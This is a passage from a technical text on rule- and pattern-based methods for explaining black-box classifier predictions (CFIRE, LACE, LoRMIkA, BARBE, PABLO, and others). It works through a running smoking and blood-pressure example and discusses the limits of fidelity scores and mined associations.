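CEGA keeps characteristic rules, which go from a class to the items its members have, whereas the discriminative rules discussed so far go from items to a class. The confidence of a characteristic rule is the share of the class that has the items. In the running example, "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" has a confidence of 0.67, while "high-risk people are smokers with high blood pressure" has a confidence of 1.0. The second confidence is higher because it excludes the 40 people who have both items but are not high-risk. Characteristic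 rules are therefore good at describing a typical member of a class but less good at showing why one person belongs to it and another does not.

CEGA's baskets can also contain items that the person does not have. If the absence of an item supports one class, CEGA adds the item to the basket for the opposite class. For example, if a non-smoker's risk is low partly because they don't smoke, CEGA adds "smoker" to a high-risk basket. This gives the search more data about a rare class, but a rule may then combine items that no single record contains together.

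Alkhatib and colleagues compared CEGA with two other rule-based methods on 20 datasets, measuring fidelity on records not used to make the rules. CEGA matched the fidelity of Anchors, which produces one rule per prediction, with far fewer rules. It had higher fidelity than GLocalX, which merges rules for single predictions into more general ones. CEGA's fidelity was higher with SHAP or Anchors as the local method than with LIME.

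### CFIRE

CFIRE, whose name stands for "closed frequent itemset rules from explanations", also mines local explanations, but its items are whole features instead of feature values. A basket might be {smoking, blood pressure}, which shows that both features mattered for a prediction but not whether the person smokes. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, describe its steps:

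1. Take all records to which the black box gives a certain class, and use a local explanation method to mark the important features of each.
2. Mine these sets of features for closed frequent patterns, the largest pattern for each group of records.
3. Turn each pattern into a rule by giving every feature in it an interval, such as "age between 40 and 55 and blood pressure above 140".
4. Choose a few rules that together cover the class, adding them one at a time.
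5. Repeat this for the other classes and put all the rules together.
6. To explain one record, find the rules that apply to it. If they point to different classes, use the one with the highest accuracy.

Most pattern mining requires cut points before the search begins, so a badly placed one can hide a combination of features. CFIRE avoids this problem by first identifying which features matter together and then setting the intervals.

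However, features can be important for the same instances without interacting. In the additive model $q = 0.1 + 0.3S + 0.3H$, smoking and blood pressure are both important for every smoker with high blood pressure. CFIRE would find the pair as easily in this model as in the running example, where the two interact.

The result also depends on the importance cutoff for including a feature in a basket. For a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise, the SHAP values relative to the average prediction are about 0.22 for smoking, 0.21 for blood pressure and 0.07 for exercise. With a cutoff of 0.1, exercise never enters the baskets of the high-risk class, so the best possible rule is "smoker with high blood pressure", which is wrong for 40 of the 120 people it covers. With a cutoff of 0.05, the rule can include exercise and match the classifier exactly.

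Müller and colleagues applied CFIRE to 50 small neural networks for each of 14 datasets, using three local methods, LIME, KernelSHAP, and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals, so it does not treat the network as a black box. This gave 2,100 sets of rules. Fidelity is the rules' F1 score on new records, counting the network's labels as correct. A record counts as ambiguous if rules for different classes apply to it. The table gives averages over the datasets.

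| Local method | Fidelity (F1) | Number of rules | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.79 | 15.6 | 37% |
| LIME | 0.79 | 12.7 | 23% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 10.7 | 23% |

Results vary widely around the averages. On one of the breast-cancer datasets, CFIRE reached a fidelity of 0.97 with KernelSHAP, using about 16 rules. On a dataset of vehicle types, fidelity was at most 0.56 with any of the three local methods. Local methods often differ in which features they rank as important, so CFIRE's rules depend on the method used. On a dataset of wines, for example, fidelity was 0.70 with LIME but 0.39 with Integrated Gradients.

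Ambiguity can be high even when fidelity is good. On a dataset of credit applications, the rules from KernelSHAP had a fidelity of 0.87, yet 79% of the records matched rules for both classes. CFIRE usually picked the rule with the right label, but a reader who saw all the applicable rules would find reasons for both outcomes.

### Pruning and overlapping rules

Müller and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity by removing rules. They count how many predictions each rule determines by being the most accurate rule that applies. "Safe" pruning removes only rules that never determine a prediction. A stronger version goes on to remove the rules that determine the fewest predictions, as long as the loss of accuracy on the records used for extraction stays below 5%.

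| Local method | Rules removed, safe | Rules removed, 5% limit | Fall in ambiguity, safe | Fall in ambiguity, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 16% | 45% | 21% | 47% |
| LIME | 8% | 37% | 9% | 32% |
| Integrated Gradients | 5% | 31% | 5% | 32% |

Fidelity on new records changed by less than 0.1% on average, even with the 5% limit. Many of CFIRE's rules are therefore not needed to reproduce the network's labels. The effect varied widely between datasets. On the artificial dataset autouniv, rules for different classes still applied to 30% to 50% of the records after pruning.

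Whether ambiguity is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. Müller and colleagues treat it as one because a reader wants to know which rule accounts for the prediction. Moradi and Samwald instead consider it a main goal of an explanation to reveal where the model's decisions are uncertain. The running example supports them in one respect. The rules "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" and "people who exercise are not high-risk" both apply to a smoker with high blood pressure who exercises. A reader needs both rules to see that this person has a combination that raises the risk and a habit that lowers it.

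Pruning can also harm individual explanations without much effect on the average. Suppose one rule decides the predictions for only the 40 smokers with high blood pressure who exercise. Removing it would change at most 4% of the labels, within the 5% limit. If the only other rule that applies to these 40 people is the one for smokers with high blood pressure, CFIRE would then give them reasons for a high-risk prediction that the classifier never made.

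## Explaining one prediction with patterns mined around it

A pattern mined over a whole dataset has the same score in everyone's explanation. To explain one person's prediction, other methods mine only records that resemble that person. They collect or generate these records, query the black box for its prediction on each, and search the records and predictions for patterns. LIME also uses a neighbourhood, but it usually fits a linear model there, which has no terms for combinations of features.

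If $N(x)$ is the neighbourhood of a record $x$ and $f$ is the black box, the support of a pattern $P$ and the average prediction for records that contain it are

$$\text{supp}_N(P) = \frac{|\{z \in N(x) : P \subseteq z\}|}{|N(x)|}, \qquad r_N(P) = \frac{\sum_{z \in N(x),\, P \subseteq z} f(z)}{|\{z \in N(x) : P \subseteq z\}|}$$

Both now depend on the person, so the same pattern can score differently in two people's explanations.

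### How the neighbourhood changes the scores

In the running example, a smoker with high blood pressure who exercises has a predicted risk of 0.4, but the risk would be 0.7 without exercise. The table gives the score of this person's full pattern, {S, H, E}, in the whole dataset and in four neighbourhoods. In each generated record, each of the person's three values stays the same with a fixed probability and otherwise flips.

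| Records mined | Support of {S, H, E} | Average risk of the other records | Odds ratio of {S, H, E} |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 records | 4% | 0.19 | 2.85 |
| Generated, each value kept with probability 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| Generated, each value kept with probability 0.8 | 51% | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| The 310 real records that differ in at most one feature | 13% | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| The 120 real smokers with high blood pressure | 33% | 0.70 | 0.29 |

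Local mining removes the problem with rare patterns. A minimum support of 10% discards {S, H, E} in the whole dataset but keeps it in all four neighbourhoods.

The odds ratio is less reassuring, because the comparison group also comes from the neighbourhood. {S, H, E} is a risk pattern in the first four rows and protective only in the last, where everyone shares the person's smoking and high blood pressure. A general distance measure would not pick out that group. For example, if it counts differing features, a smoker with normal blood pressure who exercises is as close to the person as a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise.

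The scores of shorter patterns change too. The average risk for {S, H} is 0.6 in the whole dataset, 0.55 in the first set of generated records and 0.46 in the second. As the records get closer to the person's, the average risk for every pattern in the person's record approaches their predicted risk of 0.4.

A neighbourhood can also be too small to mine. Forty records in the dataset are identical to the person's, so the 32 nearest would all have the same three values and the same prediction. Every pattern in them would have a support of 100%, and there would be nothing to compare it to.

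### LACE

Pastor (2018), in *Deriving Local Internal Logic for Black Box Models*, proposed using the neighbourhood only to find combinations and scoring them with the black box itself. Pastor and Elena Baralis developed the idea into LACE (Local Agnostic attribute Contribution Explanation), which Pastor's 2021 thesis describes in full:

1. Take the $K$ training records nearest to the person and label them with the black box.
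2. Train L3, a classifier made of mined rules, on these labels. By default, a rule needs a support of 1% and a confidence of 50%.
3. Keep the rules whose items all appear in the person's record. Each one proposes a combination.
4. Leave out the values in each combination and measure how much the black box's prediction changes. Do the same for every single feature, and for all the proposed combinations together.

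Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so LACE "leaves out" a value by replacing it with values from the data and averaging the predictions. For a set of features $D$, the prediction difference is

$$\delta(D) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-D},\, X_D)\big]$$

where $x_{-D}$ holds the person's other values, and $X_D$ is drawn from the values that $D$ takes in the data. A positive difference means that the person's values raise the predicted probability of the chosen class, and a negative one means that they lower it.

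LACE saves a great deal of computation by using rules to choose which larger sets of features to leave out. With 20 features there are about a million possible sets, but LACE tries only the single features, the few sets taken from the rules, and their union. Pastor uses real neighbours to avoid unrealistic combinations, although leaving features out still creates altered records.

Now apply the scheme to the person who smokes, has high blood pressure and exercises, with the 310 real records that differ in at most one feature as the neighbourhood. The classifier labels 80 of them high-risk. Several rules match the person and pass the thresholds. The rule "people who exercise are not high-risk" covers 230 neighbours with a confidence of 1.0, and "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" covers 120 with a confidence of 0.67. Mining has now proposed exercise on one side and {S, H} on the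 other. The scores come from the model:

| Values left out | Average prediction without them | Prediction difference for "high-risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.260 | +0.140 |
| High blood pressure | 0.264 | +0.136 |
| Exercise | 0.556 | −0.156 |
| Smoking and high blood pressure | 0.174 | +0.226 |
| All three | 0.198 | +0.202 |

The pair raises the prediction and exercise lowers it. A search over the whole dataset had trouble finding this explanation. The score for exercise is only about half of the 0.3 by which exercise lowers this person's risk, because 48% of people in the data exercise and so almost half of the replacement values leave exercise unchanged. Replacing it with "does not exercise" every time would give a score of exactly −0.3.

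Scoring by omission also shows which items the classifier ignores. Suppose again that everyone with high blood pressure takes tablets and no one else does. In the mined rules, {smoker, tablets} then has the same support and confidence as {smoker, high blood pressure}. But leaving out smoking and high blood pressure changes the prediction by 0.226, while leaving out smoking and tablets changes it by 0.140, the same as leaving out smoking alone.

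Testing whether two features interact still requires comparing the outputs for all four combinations of the two, because a prediction difference does not measure an interaction effect. The differences for smoking and high blood pressure sum to 0.276, more than the 0.226 for the pair, because leaving out either feature already removes the combination. Even the purely additive model from earlier would give the pair a larger difference than either feature has alone.

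### When two combinations each suffice

Leaving out one combination at a time can miss some effects, as Pastor shows with an artificial dataset called monks-1. Its records have six features, *a* to *f*, and belong to class 1 if *a* equals *b* or *e* is 1. Pastor trained a neural network on the dataset and explained its prediction for a record with *a* = 3, *b* = 3 and *e* = 1, which meets both conditions.

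The local rules were {*e* = 1} and {*a* = 3, *b* = 3}, the two reasons the record is in class 1. Leaving out either one barely changed the prediction, because the other still put the record in class 1. Only leaving out all three values together made a large difference, which is why LACE also scores the union of its rules. For a model that has perfectly learned the rule defining the classes, leaving out all three lowers the probability of class 1 from 1 to 0.5, the share of class 1 among all possible records.

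A Naive Bayes classifier gave this record the same label, but LACE found only the rule {*e* = 1}. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it cannot learn that *a* must equal *b*. The explanations therefore revealed a difference between two models that agreed on the prediction, whereas rules mined from the true classes would have been the same for both.

The other methods Pastor tried on the neural network each gave part of the answer. LIME gave *e* a large weight, and *a* and *b* very small ones. SHAP ranked *e* first, followed by *a* and *b*, but did not show that *a* and *b* work as a pair. Anchors returned only the rule {*e* = 1}, which is correct but leaves out the second reason.

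### How LACE sets the size of the neighbourhood

LACE uses the union of the rules to choose $K$. If the rules contain everything that matters, leaving out their items should change the prediction as much as leaving out the whole record. The gap between the two is

$$\epsilon = |\delta(\text{all features}) - \delta(U)|$$

where $U$ is the set of all features in the rules. For a large dataset, LACE starts with $K$ equal to the square root of the number of training records. It then widens the neighbourhood in steps until the gap falls below a threshold (0.02 in the experiments), starts to grow again, or $K$ becomes too large to count as local. In tests on seven datasets, this tuning reduced the gap by 47.8% on average. On COMPAS it took about 9 to 12 rounds per explanation, and on the Adult income data 21 to 26.

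In the running example, the tuning would not help. LACE uses only the rules that L3 needs to classify the neighbours, and the exercise rule already accounts for all 230 neighbours who are not high-risk. L3 would therefore set aside the weaker rule for {S, H}. With exercise as the only rule, the gap is $|0.202 - (-0.156)| = 0.358$, far above the threshold. This correctly indicates that something is missing, and LACE would widen the neighbourhood in response. But even with all 1,000 records, exercise is the only rule that L3 needs for this person.

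Users can supply the missing combination themselves in X-PLAIN, an interactive tool built on LACE. They enter a pattern they expect to matter, and the tool computes its prediction difference. They can also change a record's values and see the new explanation. In one of Pastor's examples, a Naive Bayes classifier mistakes a porpoise for a fish. The explanation for the class "mammal" shows that having fins, living in water and having no legs count against it, while producing milk counts in its favour. Changing the three unfavourable values changes the predicted label to "mammal".

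### Tests of LACE

Pastor tested whether LACE finds the right combination of features on four artificial datasets in which exactly two features determine the class. The local rules contained that pair in all 100 explanations for each model and dataset. Anchors gave exactly the pair in only about 40% of cases, and otherwise added irrelevant features. The feature ranges were set in advance to fit the true boundaries, which makes the task easier than on real data.

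For a more realistic test, Pastor planted 20 random patterns of two or three items in the COMPAS records, one at a time. Each time, Pastor gave all training records with the pattern the same label so that a random forest would learn the association. LACE returned the exact pattern in 85.7% of explanations, compared with 77.4% for Anchors.

The third test used decision trees as the black box, because the path a record takes through a tree is the true explanation of its prediction. With trees two levels deep, LACE returned the exact path for 65% of records and Anchors for 63%. With six levels, the figures fell to 16% and 9%. Most of LACE's misses at that depth contained only part of the path.

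Locality may cause some of these omissions, because a condition that all the neighbours meet cannot help distinguish their labels. Among the 310 neighbours in the running example, everyone who does not exercise also smokes and has high blood pressure. "People who do not exercise are high-risk" is therefore a perfect rule within this neighbourhood, but it is wrong for 440 of the 520 people in the whole dataset who do not exercise.

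LACE identified single features better than combinations. In the same test, it marked exactly the features on the path at every depth, while SHAP's F1 score was between 0.57 and 0.87 and LIME's between 0.42 and 0.78. The scoring favours methods that measure a feature's effect by leaving it out, because it counts any feature with a nonzero value as marked important. Leaving out one feature that is not on the path doesn't change the prediction, so LACE gives it a value of zero, whereas LIME and SHAP often give such features small values.

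### LoRMIkA

LACE's rules are only candidates. In LoRMIkA, by contrast, the mined rules are the explanation, so their scores decide what the reader sees. Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine (2019), in *LoRMIkA*, argue that the rules that predict best are not always the ones that explain best. Their method lets the user choose the measure:

1. Find the training records most similar to the person, with at least 40 from each class so that both outcomes are present.
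2. Generate further records from these. Half are points between two neighbours, $x + \alpha(y - x)$ with a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The others add a scaled difference between two neighbours to a third, $x + \sigma(y - z)$ with $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1.
3. Label the real and generated records with the black box.
4. Search for the $k$ best rules by confidence, lift, leverage, coverage (the support of the pattern) or support (of the pattern and the label together).

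The formulas in step 2 apply only to numeric features. For categorical features, a generated record copies all its values from the parent most similar to the person. In the running example, where every feature is categorical, this step would only repeat existing combinations, and it would repeat those closest to the person more often. {S, H, E} makes up 13% of the 310 neighbours, but it would make up about 24% of the records generated from two parents and 34% of those generated from three.

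The search uses OPUS, an algorithm that needs no minimum support. It skips parts of the search that cannot contain a better rule than the $k$ it has already found, and it uses Fisher's exact test to reject rules that could easily have arisen by chance. It also adjusts the confidence of patterns with few records, which the confident itemsets method does not do.

LoRMIkA sorts the rules into four kinds, depending on whether the person matches the pattern and whether the rule's label agrees with the prediction. In the running example, the prediction is "not high-risk", and the 310 neighbours give a rule of each kind:

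| | Rule agrees with the prediction | Rule contradicts the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Person matches the pattern | Exercises → not high-risk | Smoker with high blood pressure → high-risk |
| Person does not match it | Non-smoker → not high-risk | Does not exercise → high-risk |

The top row shows this person's protective habit and the combination it counteracts. The bottom row shows hypothetical changes. Quitting smoking would make the current label more secure, and giving up exercise would reverse it.

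The measure used to rank the rules affects whether the reader sees the rule about smokers with high blood pressure. Its confidence is 0.67, so a ranking by confidence puts it below every rule with a confidence of 1.0. Its lift is 2.6, because only 26% of the neighbours are high-risk. Rules for the more common label cannot have a lift above 1.35, so a ranking by lift would put the smoker rule above all of them.

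Rajapaksha and colleagues show the four kinds for a 27-year-old man with four prior offences, whom a random forest trained on COMPAS data gives a 65% probability of being high-risk:

| Kind of rule | Pattern | Label | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches him, agrees | Aged 26 to 29, violent reoffender | High | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Matches him, contradicts | Fewer than 5 prior offences | Medium or low | 0.55 | 2.31 |
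| Hypothetical, agrees | More than 6 prior offences | High | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Hypothetical, contradicts | Over 29, fewer than 4 prior offences | Medium or low | 0.87 | 3.7 |

The second rule is correct just over half the time. But only about 24% of the man's neighbours are labelled medium or low, so having fewer than five prior offences more than doubles that share. A method that keeps only high-confidence rules would leave this one out. Anchors explained the same prediction with a rule about ten different features.

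The fourth rule shows the limits of such advice. Rajapaksha and colleagues suggest that the man's predicted risk will fall if he does not reoffend for about two years. By then he will be over 29, but he will still have four prior offences, so the rule will never apply to him.

Rajapaksha and colleagues compared LoRMIkA with Anchors and with LORE, which builds a decision tree on generated neighbours. For random forests on the COMPAS data, LoRMIkA's rules covered 82% of the neighbourhood on average, compared with 49% for LORE and 8% for Anchors. Confidence was about 0.98 for all three. LoRMIkA's rules had an average lift of about 3. They used 1.4 features on average, compared with 1.6 for LORE and 4.2 for Anchors.

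These averages cannot all describe the same rules, because the lift of a rule is at most 1 divided by its coverage. A rule that covers 82% of the records therefore has a lift of at most 1.22. LoRMIkA can search for the best rules on each measure separately, while Anchors and LORE each return a single supporting rule. The three methods also build different neighbourhoods. Anchors looks for rules in one where every record has the same label, so high coverage in Anchors does not mean the same thing as high coverage in LoRMIkA.

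The stability results are easier to interpret. Over ten runs on the same 50 records, LoRMIkA's most confident supporting rule always used the same features. For Anchors on the three smaller datasets, the overlap between runs was 0.68 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. On a dataset of 581,012 records, LoRMIkA took about 38 seconds per explanation, whichever model it explained. Anchors took 2 to 41 seconds, and LORE took 7 to 289.

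None of these tests measures whether the rules describe the black box outside the records they came from. LoRMIkA never changes the person's record to check a rule, so {smoker, tablets} and {smoker, high blood pressure} would have the same score.

### BARBE

BARBE (Black-box Association Rule-Based Explanations) adds a minimal check on the model, in that it gives an explanation only if its rules reproduce the black box's label for the person. Motallebi Shabestari (2020), in *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using Association Rules*, describes these steps:

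1. Divide numerical features into ranges, such as quartiles.
2. Generate records around the person. For a numerical feature, draw a range from a bell curve centred on the person's own. For a category, draw a value according to its frequency in the training data.
3. Convert the ranges back to numbers and get the black box's labels. BARBE doesn't need probabilities.
4. Train SigDirect, a rule-based classifier that keeps only patterns with a statistically significant link to a label, according to Fisher's exact test.
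5. If SigDirect gives the person the same label as the black box, show the rules that match the person, with their support, confidence and p-value. Otherwise, show nothing.
6. Rank the features that appear in these rules by importance.

Step 2 is local only for numeric features. In the running example, every feature is categorical, so BARBE would draw records from the same distribution for everyone. {S, H, E} would have a support of $0.3 \times 0.32 \times 0.48 = 4.6\%$, hardly more than its 4% in the whole dataset. Unlike LIME, which gives more weight to generated records close to the person, BARBE counts them all equally.

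For numerical features, Motallebi Shabestari found that narrowing the bell curve made BARBE's lists of features more precise but less complete, and that widening it had the opposite effect. The p-value threshold involved a similar trade-off, and lowering it from the usual 0.05 to 0.00000005 gave fewer rules and better overall results. Such a strict threshold makes sense because generating more records makes even weak patterns significant.

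The rules that match a person can predict either label. Motallebi Shabestari calls all of these rules "applicable" and the ones that agree with the black box "applied". In the running example, "people who exercise are not high-risk" would be an applied rule, while "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" would be applicable but not applied. Showing only the applied rules gave the best results in the tests, but it would hide the combination of smoking and high blood pressure that exercise counteracts. For someone predicted to be high-risk, it would hide the protective patterns.

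Motallebi Shabestari compared BARBE with LIME and Anchors on 11 datasets, using decision trees in place of a black box so that the relevant features were known. The comparison used the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall. With 5,000 generated records, BARBE scored highest on eight datasets, Anchors on two and LIME on one. Over all 11, BARBE averaged 0.66, LIME 0.56 and Anchors 0.52. On the hepatitis data, BARBE came last, with 0.34.

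The test favours BARBE in two ways. BARBE's scores leave out every record for which SigDirect disagreed with the tree, and these are probably the harder ones. LIME's scores similarly leave out its own failures, but Anchors had to explain every record. The test also compares only lists of features, so an explanation that names the right four features but combines them wrongly would get a perfect score. The results therefore provide little evidence about BARBE's main product, the rules.

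Passing the agreement check does not show that the rules reach the label for the same reasons as the model. Even the earlier surrogate without any patterns, which labels nobody high-risk, would pass for 92% of people in the running example. The check also leaves some people with no explanation. To reduce that number, when the labels disagreed, Motallebi Shabestari reran SigDirect on a sample in which half the records had the person's label. This raised the rate of agreement without new queries to the black box.

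### BARBiE

Motallebi Shabestari also sketched an interactive version, BARBiE, but did not build it. Users would change one or more of a person's values, and BARBiE would show the black box's new label and explain it with the rules SigDirect had already learned. Users could also ask for the most similar generated record with a different label. The rules become unreliable far from the original person, so BARBiE would generate a new neighbourhood after a large change.

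*BARBiE* (Kumu, Smith and Zaiane, 2026) presents a working system that keeps BARBE's agreement check and shows if-then rules with their support, confidence and p-value. It combines the rules into a signed importance for each feature, so readers can see which features count against a prediction. When a user changes a value, the system reuses its rules instead of generating records and training SigDirect again.

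In the running example, a user could switch off exercise and see which rules match. The rule "people who exercise are not high-risk" would no longer apply. If SigDirect had learned the rule "smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise are high-risk", it would apply instead. Comparing the two makes the role of exercise clearer than either rule alone.

Kumu and colleagues tested BARBiE on four tabular datasets by having users rate how informative, understandable, trustworthy and satisfying the explanations were. BARBiE consistently received higher ratings than LIME, SHAP and BARBE. Both BARBiE and BARBE use association rules, so BARBiE's advantage over BARBE suggests that the interactivity itself helped. The ratings don't measure whether the explanations were correct, though, and people may trust a responsive tool more than its rules deserve.

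### PABLO

The same approach works for records that are sequences of events instead of rows of features. Companies and hospitals use models to predict how an ongoing process will end, for example whether a patient will return to the emergency room after discharge. Buliga and colleagues introduced PABLO (PAttern Based LOcal explanation) in 2024 to explain such predictions.

PABLO generates sequences similar to the one being explained, some with the same predicted outcome and some with a different one. It then looks for patterns that distinguish the two groups, such as "a blood test, eventually followed by antibiotics", and uses them as features in a readable surrogate model. Because it includes sequences with a different outcome, it can also show which patterns might change the prediction.

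Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns*, point out that the order of events is sometimes not enough to tell outcomes apart. In their invented example of a sepsis patient, one blood test follows another in sequences with both outcomes, so the pattern looks useless. But gaps of more than two hours between the tests go with discharge, and gaps of less than 45 minutes go with a return to the emergency room. Their extension of PABLO adds such conditions to the patterns. It improved the surrogate's accuracy by 2% to 20%, depending on the dataset.

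The example also shows how fragile a local pattern can be. The patient's tests were exactly two hours apart, as in one of the generated sequences for which the model predicted discharge. But the model predicted that the patient would return, so the gap between the tests cannot by itself explain that prediction.

The table compares the five methods by where they get their records, how they score patterns, and whether they report combinations that lower the prediction.

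| Method | Records mined | Scoring rule | Combinations that lower the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Nearest real records | Change in the black box's prediction when the values are left out | Yes, as negative differences, if the local rules propose them |
| LoRMIkA | Nearest real records and new ones generated from them | Confidence, lift, leverage, coverage or support, as the user chooses | Yes, as rules for the opposite label |
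| BARBE | Generated records | Fisher's exact test, with support and confidence | Only if it shows rules that disagree with the prediction |
| BARBiE | Records around the person | As in BARBE, plus a signed importance for each feature | For single features, as negative importance |
| PABLO | Generated sequences with both outcomes | How well a pattern separates the outcomes, and its role in the surrogate | Yes, as patterns typical of the other outcome |

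## Whether the patterns describe the model

Explanations built from patterns usually rest on an argument with three steps:

1. People with this pattern get high predictions more often than other people do.
2. Therefore the model uses the pattern.
3. Therefore the pattern explains why this person's prediction is high.

Counting records is enough to establish the first step if the analyst names a comparison group and accounts for the number of patterns tested. Neither the second step nor the third follows from the one before it.

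### A feature the model ignores

Suppose the dataset in the running example also records who drinks coffee, which the classifier ignores. Of the 120 smokers with high blood pressure, 96 drink coffee, in equal proportion whether or not they exercise. In every other group 20% do, which adds 176 people. With predicted risks as fractional counts, the table is:

| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
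|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks coffee | 82.8 | 189.2 | 272 |
| Does not drink coffee | 115.2 | 612.8 | 728 |

The odds ratio for coffee is 2.33, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 3.2, so coffee would appear in a list of risk patterns. But changing whether someone drinks coffee never changes their prediction, because the formula has no term for it. Coffee drinkers get higher predictions only because more of them smoke and have high blood pressure. More data would not help, because the association is real and would only become more certain.

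Comparing otherwise similar people helps only if the analyst matches them on the right features. Among smokers with high blood pressure, the average risk is 0.6 whether or not they drink coffee. But among all smokers, coffee has an odds ratio of 2.79, even higher than before, because smokers who drink coffee are much more likely to have high blood pressure. An analyst who adjusted for smoking alone would become more convinced that the classifier uses coffee.

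Exercise shows why the third step can fail even when the second holds. The classifier uses exercise, and people who exercise have lower predictions, with an odds ratio of 0.66. But 440 of the 480 people who exercise either don't smoke or don't have high blood pressure, and their predictions would be the same without exercise. The pattern "exercises" is therefore true of the data and names a feature the classifier uses, but exercise does not affect a non-smoker's prediction.

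### Changing the items and querying again

Changing the items in the person's record and running the model again remedies both errors. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) call a feature necessary if no set of the person's other values is enough to guarantee the label. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone, to at least one other value, changes the label, so testing a yes-or-no feature takes one query. In the running example, smoking, high blood pressure and lack of exercise are all necessary for a high-risk label, and coffee is not necessary for anyone's label.

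Changing one item at a time can also miss features that the model uses. For a non-smoker with normal blood pressure who exercises, any one of these three facts guarantees the label "not high-risk", so changing just one leaves the label unchanged. By this test, smoking looks as irrelevant as coffee. Mencía and colleagues therefore also define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of values that guarantees the label. By this definition, all three facts are relevant and coffee is not. Finding this out requires changing several items together, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no feature. LACE limits the work by changing only the combinations that its local rules propose.

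A more basic difficulty is that the changed record may not describe any real person. In the earlier example with tablets, everyone with high blood pressure takes them and no one else does. A second classifier could use the same formula with tablets in place of blood pressure. It would give the same prediction as the first for all 1,000 people, so the two would be equally accurate, and mining their predictions would produce the same patterns. Only querying a record with high blood pressure but no tablets, or the reverse, could distinguish them.

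Whether the answer to that query matters depends on how people will use the classifier. If a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise stops taking the tablets, the second classifier lowers the predicted risk from 0.7 to 0.2, which could be a dangerous mistake. If no such patient ever appears, the two classifiers will always agree in practice. A trained model also had no examples of such patients to learn from, so its output for them may reflect little more than how its training method handles cases missing from the data.

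Users can rule out some impossible records in advance. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, describe limits on the changes that a search may make. For example, a person's gender must stay the same, and a person given a higher degree must also be at least four years older. But someone has to write these limits down, and Geng and colleagues say that estimating realistic combinations of values, including how one feature affects another, is still a hard problem.

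Shapley-based methods face the same choice when they define the effect of knowing a feature's value. Xu and colleagues distinguish two definitions, and their own method works with either:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(L) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_L = x_L], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(L) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_L = x_L)]$$

The observational version averages the predictions for people who already have the values in $L$. Coffee drinkers have an average predicted risk of 0.304, compared with 0.198 for everyone, so coffee appears to add 0.106. The interventional version assigns those values to everyone and leaves the rest of each record unchanged. Assigning coffee to everyone changes no predictions, so its effect is zero. For a coffee-drinking smoker with high blood pressure who exercises, coffee's full Shapley value is about +0.06 in the observational version and 0 in the interventional one. The interventional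 version correctly shows that the model doesn't use coffee, but it may combine values that never occur together.

### What fidelity scores miss

Fidelity scores compare only outputs, so they can't show whether an explanation and the model produce those outputs in the same way. The table gives three surrogates for the running example, each of which labels one group high-risk and everyone else not high-risk.

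| Group that the surrogate labels high-risk | Agreement with the classifier | Items the classifier ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with high blood pressure | 96% | none |
| Smokers with high blood pressure who drink coffee and do not exercise | 98.4% | coffee |
| Smokers who take tablets and do not exercise | 100% | tablets |

Only the least faithful of the three contains no irrelevant features. Testing on new people from the same population would not change their order, because coffee and tablets would still occur alongside the features that matter. A low score is more informative than a high one because it proves that the explanation is wrong for some people.

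One response is to require a surrogate to match the model on every recorded observation, without claiming that it describes the model's "true reasoning". Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They would keep one surrogate for as long as the model is in use and revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They borrow this standard from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe. The tablets surrogate would meet the standard until someone recorded a prediction for a patient who has high blood pressure but takes no tablets.

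### Suppressor variables

Coffee is associated with the predictions although the model ignores it. A model can also use a feature that has no association with the outcome. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, is used to remove noise from another feature. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and records the weight of the clothes separately. A model that predicts an illness from body weight subtracts the weight of the clothes from the total. The weight of the clothes is unrelated to the illness, but changing it changes the prediction.

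*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the simplest case as $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ the disturbance. The model computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the two columns have weights of 1 and −1 and look equally important.

They then combine a suppressor with an exclusive-or interaction:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \text{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

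The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. It needs $x_3$ to cancel the disturbance, although $x_3$ by itself contains no information about the class. In a simulation with 2,500 records, LIME, KernelSHAP and a gradient-based method all gave substantial importance to $x_3$.

Gjølbye and colleagues regard this as a false positive and propose a correction called PatternLocal, whose "pattern" is a list of feature weights, not an itemset. The method fits a linear surrogate near the instance, as LIME does, but then scores each feature by its covariance with the surrogate's output. In the two-column example, $x_2$ has zero covariance with $s$, so it scores zero. In the exclusive-or example, the score of $x_3$ also falls to nearly zero. PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on test images in which a known shape determines the class. However, that test counts any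 importance outside the shape as an error, even where the classifier uses the background to cancel noise in the shape.

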